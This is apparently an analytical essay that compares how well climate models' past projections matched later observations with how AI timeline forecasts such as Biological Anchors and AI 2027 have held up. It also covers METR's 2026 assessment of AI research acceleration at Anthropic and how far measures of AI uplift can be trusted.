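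A model that does well on recent warming can still get the ice age wrong. *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (2021) describes an ice age test of CESM2, an American GCM with a high climate sensitivity. CESM2 simulated an ice age more than 11°C colder than the pre-industrial climate, whereas the IPCC's estimate is 5°C to 7°C. A strong cloud feedback in the newest version of the model's atmosphere caused the excess cooling, and an earlier version had cooled less. The study concluded that CESM2 probably projects too much future warming as well.

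Before running this test, researchers already knew roughly how cold the ice age had been. But modelling groups develop GCMs mainly by comparing them with the modern climate, and CESM2 could hardly have missed by so much if its developers had tuned it to the ice age.

The weakness of these tests is that researchers have to infer ancient temperatures from fossils, pollen and sediments, and the estimates change. Cooper (2026), in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st century warming*, notes that recent work has raised temperature estimates by 1°C for the Pliocene, which includes the warm period of three million years ago. The regions that warmed or cooled most in the past also differ from those in projections for this century. Feedbacks depend on where the warming occurs, so a model that reproduces an ancient climate may still project this century's warming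 incorrectly.

### The forecast after Pinatubo

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 and put 20 to 30 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas formed droplets of sulphuric acid that reflected sunlight. James Hansen's group at NASA estimated the resulting forcing from early measurements and used it in the GCM behind their 1988 global warming projections. *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, 1992) forecast that cooling would begin late in 1991 and peak at about half a degree late in 1992, and that record warmth would return later in the decade. Before the outcome was known, Hansen told The Christian Science Monitor that the eruption was "an acid test" of the modelling.

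The model's forecast of the cooling after Mount Pinatubo erupted was largely right. Parker, Wilson and colleagues found in *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures* that the eruption cooled the Earth's surface by up to 0.5°C for some months in mid-1992. Discover (1994) reported that temperatures were lowest late in 1992, as forecast, and recovered gradually in 1993. The model also correctly forecast cool summers in continental interiors. New temperature records followed later in the 1990s.

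A follow-up paper, *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (Hansen, Sato and colleagues, 1996), found that the model got some details wrong. It cooled the surface somewhat too much, warmed the stratosphere for too short a time, and did not fully reproduce two unusually mild winters over the northern continents. The model had only nine layers of air, with one or two in the stratosphere, and its ocean currents could not respond to the eruption.

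Hansen, Sato and colleagues also averaged the temperature record after five large eruptions, beginning with Krakatau in 1883. The average peak cooling was about 0.25°C, half the cooling that models typically produced for eruptions of this size. They suggested several explanations, including that the forcing estimates may have been wrong and that El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperature, may have hidden some of the cooling.

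The Pinatubo forecast is strong evidence that a GCM can predict roughly the right temperature change from a known forcing over a few years, because no one could have tuned the model to the result. It is much weaker evidence about the eventual warming from doubled CO2. The droplets fell out of the stratosphere within a few years, before the ocean could fully respond, and Hansen, Sato and colleagues note that such a brief response depends only weakly on climate sensitivity.

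### Seventeen projections and what happened next

The best test of how well models project long-term warming is to compare old projections with the temperatures that followed. Hausfather and colleagues searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected global temperature and gave the CO2 levels behind the projection. They found 11 papers with 14 projections, the earliest from 1970, and added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports. They compared each of the 17 projections with five temperature records, from its publication to 2017 or the end of the model run, whichever came first. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

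| | Temperature over time | After correction for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with observations | 10 | 14 |
| Too much warming | 4 | 2 |
| Too little warming | 3 | 1 |
| Average skill | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The skill scores use a baseline of no change, so an average of 0.69 means the typical error was about a third of that from assuming no warming. The best score for temperature over time was 0.93, for one of the scenarios Hansen's group published in 1981. The 1970s projections are especially impressive because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for several decades.

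The correction in the right-hand column separates errors in the physics from errors about emissions. For each projection, and for the real world, Hausfather and colleagues calculated

implied transient response = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled CO2, 3.7 watts per square metre. ΔT is the change in temperature, and ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity. The result is an estimate of how much the world would have warmed by the time CO2 doubled, based on the warming per unit of forcing so far.

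Suppose a model projected 0.75°C of warming from a forcing increase of 1.5 watts, but the forcing rose by only 1 watt and the world warmed by 0.5°C. The projection was 50% too warm, but the implied transient response is 1.85°C for both the model (3.7 × 0.75/1.5) and the world (3.7 × 0.5/1), so the whole error came from the assumed emissions.

The calculation leaves out volcanoes and changes in the Sun, since temperature does not respond immediately to a sudden jump in forcing. It also requires an estimate of the actual forcing that is independent of the model being tested. Correcting an AI timeline forecast this way would require knowing how much compute developers actually used, which outsiders have mostly had to guess.

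The correction made five more projections consistent with observations and raised the skill scores of all five. It made one projection inconsistent, J. Murray Mitchell's from 1970, whose skill score fell from 0.91 to 0.41 because the correction removed only one of its two offsetting errors. Several other early projections also lost skill, so the average did not improve.

Rasool and Schneider's 1971 projection was the only one with too little warming after the correction. According to Schmidt, their calculation left out the way the stratosphere adjusts to added CO2 and some of the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Schneider identified the problem in 1975 and published a much more accurate projection with Thompson in 1981.

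### Hansen's 1988 projections

Hansen's 1988 paper best illustrates the correction and also shows where it fails. Its three scenarios used the same general circulation model with different forcings.

| | Scenario A (high) | Scenario B (middle) | Scenario C (drastic cuts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in forcing | 97% faster than the actual growth | 27% faster | Roughly zero after 2000 |
| Projected warming per decade, 1984–2017 | 0.33°C | 0.28°C | 0.16°C |
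| Skill, temperature over time | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Skill after correction | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

The world warmed by 0.19°C to 0.21°C per decade over those years, depending on the temperature record, which was faster than in scenario C and slower than in scenario B. Gavin Schmidt explains in *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018) that scenarios A and B had nearly the right growth in CO2 but too much methane, nitrous oxide and ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Hansen's group designed the scenarios in 1983, before governments agreed to phase out CFCs.

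From 1988 to 2017, scenario B warmed about 54% more than the world did. Its forcing grew 27% too fast, so its warming per unit of forcing was about 21% too high (1.54/1.27 = 1.21). Wrong emissions therefore explain about half of the excess warming. That 21% is within the uncertainty of the observations, but the model may also have been somewhat too sensitive. Its climate sensitivity was 4.2°C, and Schmidt estimates that 3.6°C would have matched the observations better.

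Scenario A's skill of 0.38 implies that it warmed about 62% too much. Dividing that warming ratio of 1.62 by the forcing ratio of 1.97 gives 0.82, so its warming per unit of forcing was about 18% too low. Scenarios A and B share the same physics, so much of the difference between them in warming per unit of forcing probably comes from the correction itself, which assumes that warming keeps pace with forcing. When forcing rises very quickly, as in scenario A, the ocean delays more of the warming. In scenario C, the forcing levelled off but the ocean kept warming, so the correction made the model look far too sensitive.

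RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, extends the comparison to the end of 2025. The world has warmed by 0.23°C per decade since 1984, compared with 0.29°C in scenario B. The gap has narrowed since 2017, but critics can still make the model look badly wrong by quoting only scenario A.

### How far the test reaches

The 17 projections amount to fewer than 17 independent tests, because Hansen's group produced five of them, three with a single model. Only four came directly from GCMs: the three 1988 scenarios and a 1993 projection by Manabe and Stouffer. The rest came from simple energy-balance models, which calculate the planet's temperature without simulating its winds and rainfall. The IPCC's early projections used simple models that researchers had tuned to GCM results. The test therefore strongly supports the basic physics of global warming but is much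 less informative about the detailed processes in a GCM.

Some early models were also partly right by luck, because two errors partly cancelled. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing at once, ignoring the delay caused by the ocean, so they warmed too much for each unit of forcing. They also left out greenhouse gases other than CO2, which made the total forcing too low.

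The no-change baseline was reasonable for the early projections. By 2001, however, warming was obvious, and a forecaster could have done well by extending the recent trend. A high skill score for the IPCC's 2001 report is therefore less impressive than the same score for a 1972 paper.

All 17 projections are of global mean temperature, over periods of 16 to 40 years in which forcing mostly rose steadily. A model could pass this test and still be wrong about warming after several centuries or about rainfall in one country.

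### Rainfall, winds and the Pacific

The IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* (2021) reports that the newest GCMs simulate most large-scale features of the climate better than earlier ones but still make errors in regional rainfall. Simpson and colleagues list several regional failures. Models do not reproduce the strengthening of the winter winds over the North Atlantic since 1951 or its effects on European rainfall. They also underestimate how much summers in western and central Europe have warmed and dried. In arid regions, models project more moisture in the air near the ground, but observers have found no increase on average.

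The most prominent failure is in the tropical Pacific. In most models, greenhouse gases warm the eastern side more than the western side. Since 1979 the west has warmed more, and part of the east has cooled. Simpson and colleagues examined 495 simulations of the period up to 2023, and only one had a trend as strong as the best estimate of the observed trend. Only 20 had a trend as strong as even the lowest estimate. Natural variations in the Pacific are large, but in the models they are rarely large enough to explain the difference.

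This error matters beyond the Pacific because Pacific surface temperatures affect winds and rainfall around the world. It also makes the models' success with global temperature harder to interpret. Models that warm the eastern Pacific more tend to warm the whole planet more, so the error probably makes some of them too warm. But the world has warmed more than the models would suggest given how little the eastern Pacific has warmed. A model with the right Pacific pattern and no other changes might therefore project too little global warming.

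A match with observed Arctic sea ice loss can also mislead. An earlier study found that the only CMIP5 simulations that lost enough ice also warmed the whole planet too much.

Some apparent failures turned out to be errors in the observations or in the comparison. Researchers once thought that extremely cold winter weather was becoming more common in the northern hemisphere, contrary to the models. The increase disappeared once they accounted for changes in where measurements were taken. Simpson and colleagues add that a discrepancy is probably easier to publish than a success, and that researchers who test enough regions and variables will find some mismatches by chance.

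### The heat of 2023 and 2024

Global temperature set a record in 2023 and again in 2024, when it was 1.47°C above the 1850–1900 average. From 2011 to 2025 the world warmed by about 0.4°C per decade, roughly twice the rate for most of the period since 1970. In The Climate Brink, Hausfather examines whether this warming is faster than models projected.

| Models | Warming since 1970, compared with observations | Recent trends |
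|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | About the same | Too slow, with observations above the models' range for trends that start after about 2004 |
| CMIP5 | About 10% faster | Too slow, with observations above the range over the past 18 years |
| CMIP6, all models | About 23% faster | Slightly slower than observed |
| CMIP6 without the hot models | Similar to CMIP5 | Observations within the range |

Much of the comparison since 1970 is a hindcast. The CMIP6 groups used recorded forcing up to 2014, so only the last 11 of the 56 years test a projection. The recorded forcing for CMIP3 ended in 2000, so it has a longer and more informative record of projections.

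The recent trend could mean that the hot models were right, but Hausfather thinks it is too early to tell. The 15-year period began with a strong La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, and an El Niño raised temperatures near the end. Hausfather cites an estimate that human activity is now causing about 0.27°C of warming per decade, which fits the CMIP6 models if the hot ones are excluded. A similar dispute arose when warming seemed to slow between 1998 and 2012. That gap between models and observations was smaller than the present one and in the opposite direction, and it largely vanished as scientists corrected the ocean data and natural variations reversed.

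Changes in forcing may explain part of the excess heat. Berkeley Earth (2026), a group that compiles temperature records, attributes some of it to cleaner air, because air pollution reflects sunlight and increases cloud cover. The 2022 eruption of the Hunga Tonga volcano may have added a little. If the air became cleaner faster than the modellers' scenarios assumed, some of the mismatch comes from wrong assumptions about emissions, just as Hansen's scenario B assumed higher CFC emissions than occurred.

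The difference between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it loses has also grown faster since 2001 than models simulate. This discrepancy is harder to attribute to a few warm years. Simpson and colleagues think the models' error in the Pacific may be partly responsible.

The older models still look accurate on the longer-term trend. Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and projects that it will pass 1.5°C in about four years. The averages of the CMIP3 models, run in about 2004, and the CMIP5 models, run in about 2011, cross 1.5°C around 2030. The average of all CMIP6 models crossed it around 2025.

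Hansen and Hausfather also disagreed about whether 2026 would be the warmest year on record. On 2 June Hausfather put the chance at 26.6%, while Hansen (2026), in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, predicted that it would be. Even if Hansen had been certain, a record would favour his forecast over Hausfather's by less than four to one, and a single year is little evidence about the warming rate over decades.

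## How AI timeline forecasts have done against later events

Nobody can yet score an AI timeline model's main prediction, because AGI has not arrived. Forecasters can still check the growth rates used to predict the date, and for Biological Anchors they now have more than five years of data.

### Scoring Biological Anchors

In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared the inputs of Cotra's 2020 forecast with what had happened since. He used figures from John Crox, who had graded Davidson's 2023 model against Epoch AI's data. Cotra had come close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. The largest error was in software efficiency, which Cotra expected to grow by 30% a year. It grew by about 200% a year, meaning it roughly tripled annually.

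The skill score that Hausfather and colleagues used for temperature can also show where this error lay. In the table below, the score compares yearly growth on a logarithmic scale, with no growth as the baseline.

| | Cotra's assumed growth per year | Epoch's estimate of actual growth | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | 0.80 |
| Software efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | 0.24 |
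| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 0.54 |

Software accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in effective compute. Much of the rest probably comes from longer training runs, which Cotra left out. The 17 climate projections had an average skill of 0.69, but they faced a harder baseline, because a forecaster in the 1970s could reasonably expect no warming, while hardly anyone in 2020 expected AI developers to stop buying chips.

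Small errors in an annual growth rate compound. Over ten years, 1.3-fold annual growth multiplies efficiency by about 14, while threefold growth multiplies it by about 59,000. That is a difference of roughly 4,300 times, or six and a half years of progress at Cotra's overall rate. Even the unadjusted 1.7-fold figure from Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition study would have multiplied efficiency by only about 200. Later research found that measured software progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and is slowest on those where researchers have already made the easy gains, as they had in image recognition.

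### What the corrected models say

Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch's growth rates, much as climate scientists correct an old projection for forcing, and the model's median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. A rough calculation gives a similar date for Cotra's 2020 model. The trillion-fold growth in effective compute that takes about 22 years at Cotra's rate takes less than 12 at Epoch's, which gives a date of about 2032. Correcting only software efficiency would give about 2033.

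Alexander concludes that Cotra got almost everything right and that one bad estimate made the forecast date wrong. He may be right, but correcting that estimate provides a much weaker test than correcting Hansen's climate projections did. Hausfather and colleagues could compare Hansen's corrected projections with measured warming, while a corrected date of 2030 can only be compared with other forecasts, which use much of the same data.

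The correction is also more favorable to the AI model than to climate models. Emissions are an input to climate models, but the pace of software improvement is a large part of what an AI timeline model is meant to predict. The replacement figures are uncertain because they rely on outsiders' estimates of compute.

The correction leaves Cotra's estimate of how much computation transformative AI needs, and events have tested only one end of that estimate. One version assumed that the AI would have to plan only seconds ahead. AI systems can now do most tasks that take people seconds, and Alexander considers that version ruled out. Keeping only the most plausible version, a human brain planning hours to days ahead, barely changes the model's forecast date.

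Cotra's stated uncertainty range was also too narrow. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. About two years after Cotra's forecast, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, pointed out a likely cause. Cotra had entered software progress and the fall in computing prices as fixed values, when they should have been ranges that could change over time.

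### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies to Alexander

Yudkowsky had argued that the method could not work. He reasoned that if the existing approach to AI would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find a better one, so AGI would probably come sooner. Alexander agrees that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI sooner, but thinks the reason turned out to be that the existing approach produced results early.

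One published reply to Alexander argues that Yudkowsky's new approach did arrive, as test-time compute. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier GPT generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before, so something other than larger training runs must have driven much of the progress. A defender of Cotra answered that letting a system reason for longer soon costs more than hiring a person. On this view, test-time compute brought a single gain worth about two years and did not change the long-run trend.

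The reply also criticizes multiplying guesses together. If each of five guesses is off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the result is typically off by a factor of about five, which is good enough for many purposes. But one guess that is off by a factor of thousands ruins the result, and averaging several estimates does not help if the reasoning behind all of them is unsound.

Yudkowsky's forecast of "sooner than the 2050s" looks better today than Cotra's median, but it is also much easier to get right because it covers every date in the next three decades. Many different arguments could have led to it.

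Cotra has since made forecasts that can be tested sooner. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within two months METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. By November the best systems had reached about one working week (40 hours), which matched Cotra's 80th percentile, although METR had changed its tasks by then. One outcome in five should be that high or higher, so the miss was mild, but it was in the same direction as the 2020 miss.

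### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains many dated numbers. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimated a pace for each number in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), where 50% means that a quantity moved half as fast as predicted. It estimated overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
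| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall estimate of progress, as a percentage of the predicted pace, depends on how the graders average the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so the project averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress on time horizons was 66% of the pace in the project's published curve, which contained an error, and 104% of the pace in a corrected curve.

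In the newsletter Second Thoughts, an outside reviewer argued that the 65% figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. The reviewer thought the most important prediction was uplift, where the project had graded its own pace at only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the grade was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. For example, suppose they had expected uplift to rise from 1.2 to 1.5 in a year, and later decided that it had really risen from 1.0 to 1.3. The rise would match the prediction, but measured from the original starting point of 1.2 it would be only 0.1, a third of what they predicted.

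Their reply is fair about the trend, but it also means that in April 2025 they were wrong about the then-current value of the quantity their takeoff forecast depends on most.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was at 70% to 90% of the pace in its scenario. Part of the change from its earlier estimate may come from the grading, since the project had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that AI systems had missed. The project said its biggest error was about public attention to AI, because the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase. The scenario also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened. It was more accurate about the technical gap, placing the best Chinese systems about six months behind when the measured gap was about seven.

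The people who made the predictions also graded them. They chose the measures, estimated the ones that nobody can observe, and decided how to combine them. They published their spreadsheet, so others can redo the calculation. They also use the result in new forecasts. The scenario reached full coding automation 1.75 years after April 2025. At 75% of that pace, it would take 2.33 years, until mid-2027. Kokotajlo moved a forecast one month earlier partly for this reason.

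That step assumes the pace will hold through a very different period. One reader of Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* is two stories, with fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and an enormous jump afterwards. Accurate predictions about the ordinary progress are little evidence that the predicted jump will happen.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing around 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

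The main evidence of a speed-up is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

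METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7.

Outsiders cannot check that attribution because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it redacted this information because it could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

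METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it was not completely independent. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. By contrast, climate researchers who disagree about warming can check the same public temperature data.

Even so, this is the best evidence so far that the feedback in takeoff models has begun, and it went against some informed expectations. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Results from unreleased models do not fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, although results from public models alone could.

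Mowshowitz also puts the finding several months ahead of *AI 2027*, in which uplift reaches 1.9 at the end of 2026. The comparison is inexact because the scenario's figure is for the speed of software research, while METR's is for the growth of benchmark scores from all causes.

### How much faster people work

If models improve twice as fast, the people building them must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more:

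1. Software is only one source of progress, along with training compute. If software normally supplies between half and two-thirds of the growth, it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. To allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute grows as before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
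3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final guess is about 10.

Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the second step depends heavily on labour's share of research. With a share of 35%, the top of METR's range for its own timelines model, the required uplift would be 7 to 23 before allowing for harder ideas.

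Direct measurements of uplift disagree widely:

| Source and period | Method | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | Timed coding tasks | 0.84 |
| Anthropic heavy users, September 2025 | Own estimates, coding | 1.25 |
| METR, from August 2025 | Timed coding tasks | 1.04 for new participants, 1.22 for returning ones |
| *My picture of the present in AI*, early 2026 | Outside estimate, research engineering | 1.4, rising to 1.6 |
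| Anthropic staff, April 2026 | Own estimates, coding | 4 |
| Kwa, second quarter of 2026 | Inferred from the amount of code | 2.8 |
| Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | Informal own estimates | 12 |

Large improvements in AI tools over this period explain some of the increase, but the estimates for spring 2026 alone range from about 1.6, in *My picture of the present in AI*, to 4.

METR's trials have the strongest design. Experienced programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. The early trial found that AI slowed programmers by 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. In a February update, METR (2026) explained why the later trial, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, was unreliable. Some programmers stayed away, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding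 jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. People running several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Even the better result, for returning programmers, was statistically compatible with no speed-up.

The randomised trial became harder to run as AI became more useful, but surveys have problems too. METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A few enthusiasts can also raise a survey's average. In one survey of Anthropic's heaviest users, the median uplift was 2 and the mean was above 3. The commenter wunan suspected that both figures were inflated.

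AI can also increase speed more than value, as METR (2026) pointed out in a survey of 349 technical workers. With AI, a researcher might take an hour to build an interactive chart that would once have taken days, but this adds little value if the chart was not worth days of work.

Kwa estimated the uplift from Anthropic's statement that its staff were producing eight times as much code, rather than from self-reports. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and coding and other work can partly substitute for each other, the implied uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8. This assumes that a line of code is as valuable as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the reasoning. One reader replied that making code easier to produce lets a team try more product ideas but doesn't make each idea more likely to be good.

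### Thermometers and benchmarks

The five temperature records used in the climate tests agree to within about 0.02°C per decade over the period of Hansen's projections, so the choice of record hardly affects whether a projection passes. An AI forecast can pass or fail depending on the measure used. The grading of *AI 2027*, for example, gave 17% on one measure and 104% on another.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues report that leading ones often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems get nearly everything right. Some test questions also leak into training data, which raises scores without any gain in ability. If two systems solve 96 and 98 of a saturated benchmark's 100 tasks, the second may be slightly better or vastly better, but luck could also explain a difference of two tasks. The same problem made the interval for Claude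 Opus 4.6's time horizon so wide, and METR says that Anthropic's internal benchmarks are nearing saturation as well.

Evaluators can add harder tasks, but then they have to link the new scores to the old ones. Climate scientists face a similar problem when ships or weather stations change instruments, but they can run the old and new instruments side by side, and both measure temperature in degrees. A harder set of programming tasks may measure a somewhat different ability. Task lengths also depend on human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that counting the failed ones would raise AI time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, and outsiders lack the data to check.

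AI may improve fastest at the tasks that are easiest to score. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked AI systems to score philosophical arguments, a task that depends on judgment, they did worse than people. METR's finding at Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks, so it may overstate the acceleration in work that sets the direction of research.

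### The parts of a takeoff model that remain untested

METR's assessment supports one link in the takeoff loop, from better AI to faster research. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. No data exist on how research proceeds once people stop contributing.

The effect of a fixed supply of chips is also untested. Anthropic was buying more compute throughout the period, so we cannot tell from its experience whether AI labour alone would keep research accelerating. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. No one has measured research taste above the level of the best human experts either.

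The outside reviewer in Second Thoughts argued that people who expect an explosion and those who expect slower, messier change will make much the same predictions until AI is close to fully replacing human workers. Lifland disagreed and expected careful observers to find useful evidence before then.

Settling the matter with that evidence would take more than two years of fully automated research if measurements of acceleration are as uncertain as METR's, whose interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is almost a factor of two wide. In the two worked cases of the growth equation, the growth rates differ by a factor of two only after five doublings, which take 26 months on the explosive path and 35 months on the slowing one.

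## What agreement and disagreement among models show

Climate modelling groups run their models on the same experiments and publish the output. Agreement among the models is strong evidence only if their errors are largely independent, but climate models share a good deal of code. There are fewer AI timeline models, and they are even more closely related.

### Many models, one experiment

The comparison is called the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). For each round, the organisers specify a set of experiments. In the sixth round, CMIP6, modellers simulated past warming, as well as future warming under set emissions scenarios. In another experiment, they suddenly quadrupled CO2, ran each model for 150 simulated years and estimated its climate sensitivity from the result. According to *ClimDetect* (2024), CMIP6 involved over 100 models from more than 50 groups.

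CMIP grew out of a comparison of atmosphere-only models in the late 1980s, when about ten groups could run such experiments. *The CUISINES Framework for Conducting Exoplanet Model Intercomparison Projects, Version 1.0* (2024), a plan for similar comparisons of models of planets around other stars, says the early rounds of CMIP aimed first to document, explain and fix the models' systematic errors. Groups also convert their output to a common format, so outsiders can compare models they did not build.

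Because every modeling team uses the same emissions scenarios, differences in long-term warming come mostly from the models. Charney's group had only two teams' models to compare in 1979, but researchers can now compare dozens of models using public data.

### Models with common ancestors

If 24 models had independent errors of the same typical size, averaging them would reduce the error by a factor of √24, or about 4.9. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022) cites an estimate that the 24 models in CMIP3 were equivalent to only about eight independent ones, which would reduce the error by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the models share. For example, nearly every simulation gets the recent warming pattern in the tropical Pacific wrong, which was discovered only by comparing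 the simulations with observations.

In *Climate model genealogy*, Knutti and colleagues (2013) found that most CMIP5 models closely resembled their predecessors and that some exchanged ideas and code with other models. They warned that this dependence "largely goes unnoticed". Kuma and colleagues later traced the ancestry of 167 models and sorted them into about a dozen families. The three largest supplied about 70% of the model runs in CMIP6, up from 52% in CMIP5. A family can grow large for reasons other than accuracy. The largest descends from an American model whose code is public, while models with private code have mostly stayed at the centres that built them.

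A large family of related models can distort an average. Suppose six related models have a sensitivity of 5°C and four unrelated ones have 3°C. The plain average is 4.2°C, but counting the six related models as one lowers it to 3.4°C. When Kuma and colleagues weighted real models by ancestry, the gap in average sensitivity between CMIP5 and CMIP6 fell from 0.47°C to 0.06°C. The same weighting widened the gap in forcing, so ancestry explains only part of the difference between the two rounds.

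Related models do not always behave alike. All six CMIP6 models descended from one British model had above-average climate sensitivity, but sensitivity varied widely among the 17 in the American family. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024) points out that groups tune shared components separately. Giving less weight to related models may also discount a component that groups copied because it worked well.

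### The models that warmed too much

About 18% of CMIP6 models had a climate sensitivity above 5°C, and 27% were more sensitive than any CMIP5 model, according to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022). The CMIP6 models treated clouds and ice in more detail. Scientists expect models to converge as they become more realistic, but a single improvement can change a model's sensitivity in ways that are often impossible to predict (Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues, *Climate simulations*, 2022).

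Earlier IPCC reports had mostly weighted each model equally. The average had outperformed any individual model, and the spread had roughly matched the uncertainty suggested by other evidence. Neither was still true in CMIP6, because it included so many hot models.

*An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) provided the other evidence. It combined studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates. All three were hard to reconcile with a sensitivity below 2°C, and ancient climates gave the strongest evidence against values above 4.5°C. The researchers judged the three lines to be largely independent, which makes their agreement much more informative. Suppose each line favours 3°C over 1.5°C by four to one. Three independent lines together favour it by 64 to one, but if all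 three rest on the same data, together they may still favour it by only four to one.

The IPCC adopted a similar range in 2021:

| Assessment | Likely range of sensitivity | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | Not given |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 2–5°C |

"Likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The Charney report gave no probability for its range. When Sherwood and colleagues varied their assumptions, their likely range stayed between 2.3°C and 4.5°C. The average sensitivity of the CMIP6 models, about 3.8°C, is inside all these ranges but near the top of the two recent likely ranges.

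The IPCC projected temperature by combining a simple, fast climate model that used the assessed sensitivity with three studies that gave less weight to poorly performing models. By 2100, this "assessed warming" was 0.2°C to 0.7°C lower than the raw CMIP6 average, depending on the emissions scenario. That is 15% to 29% less warming relative to 2015–2020.

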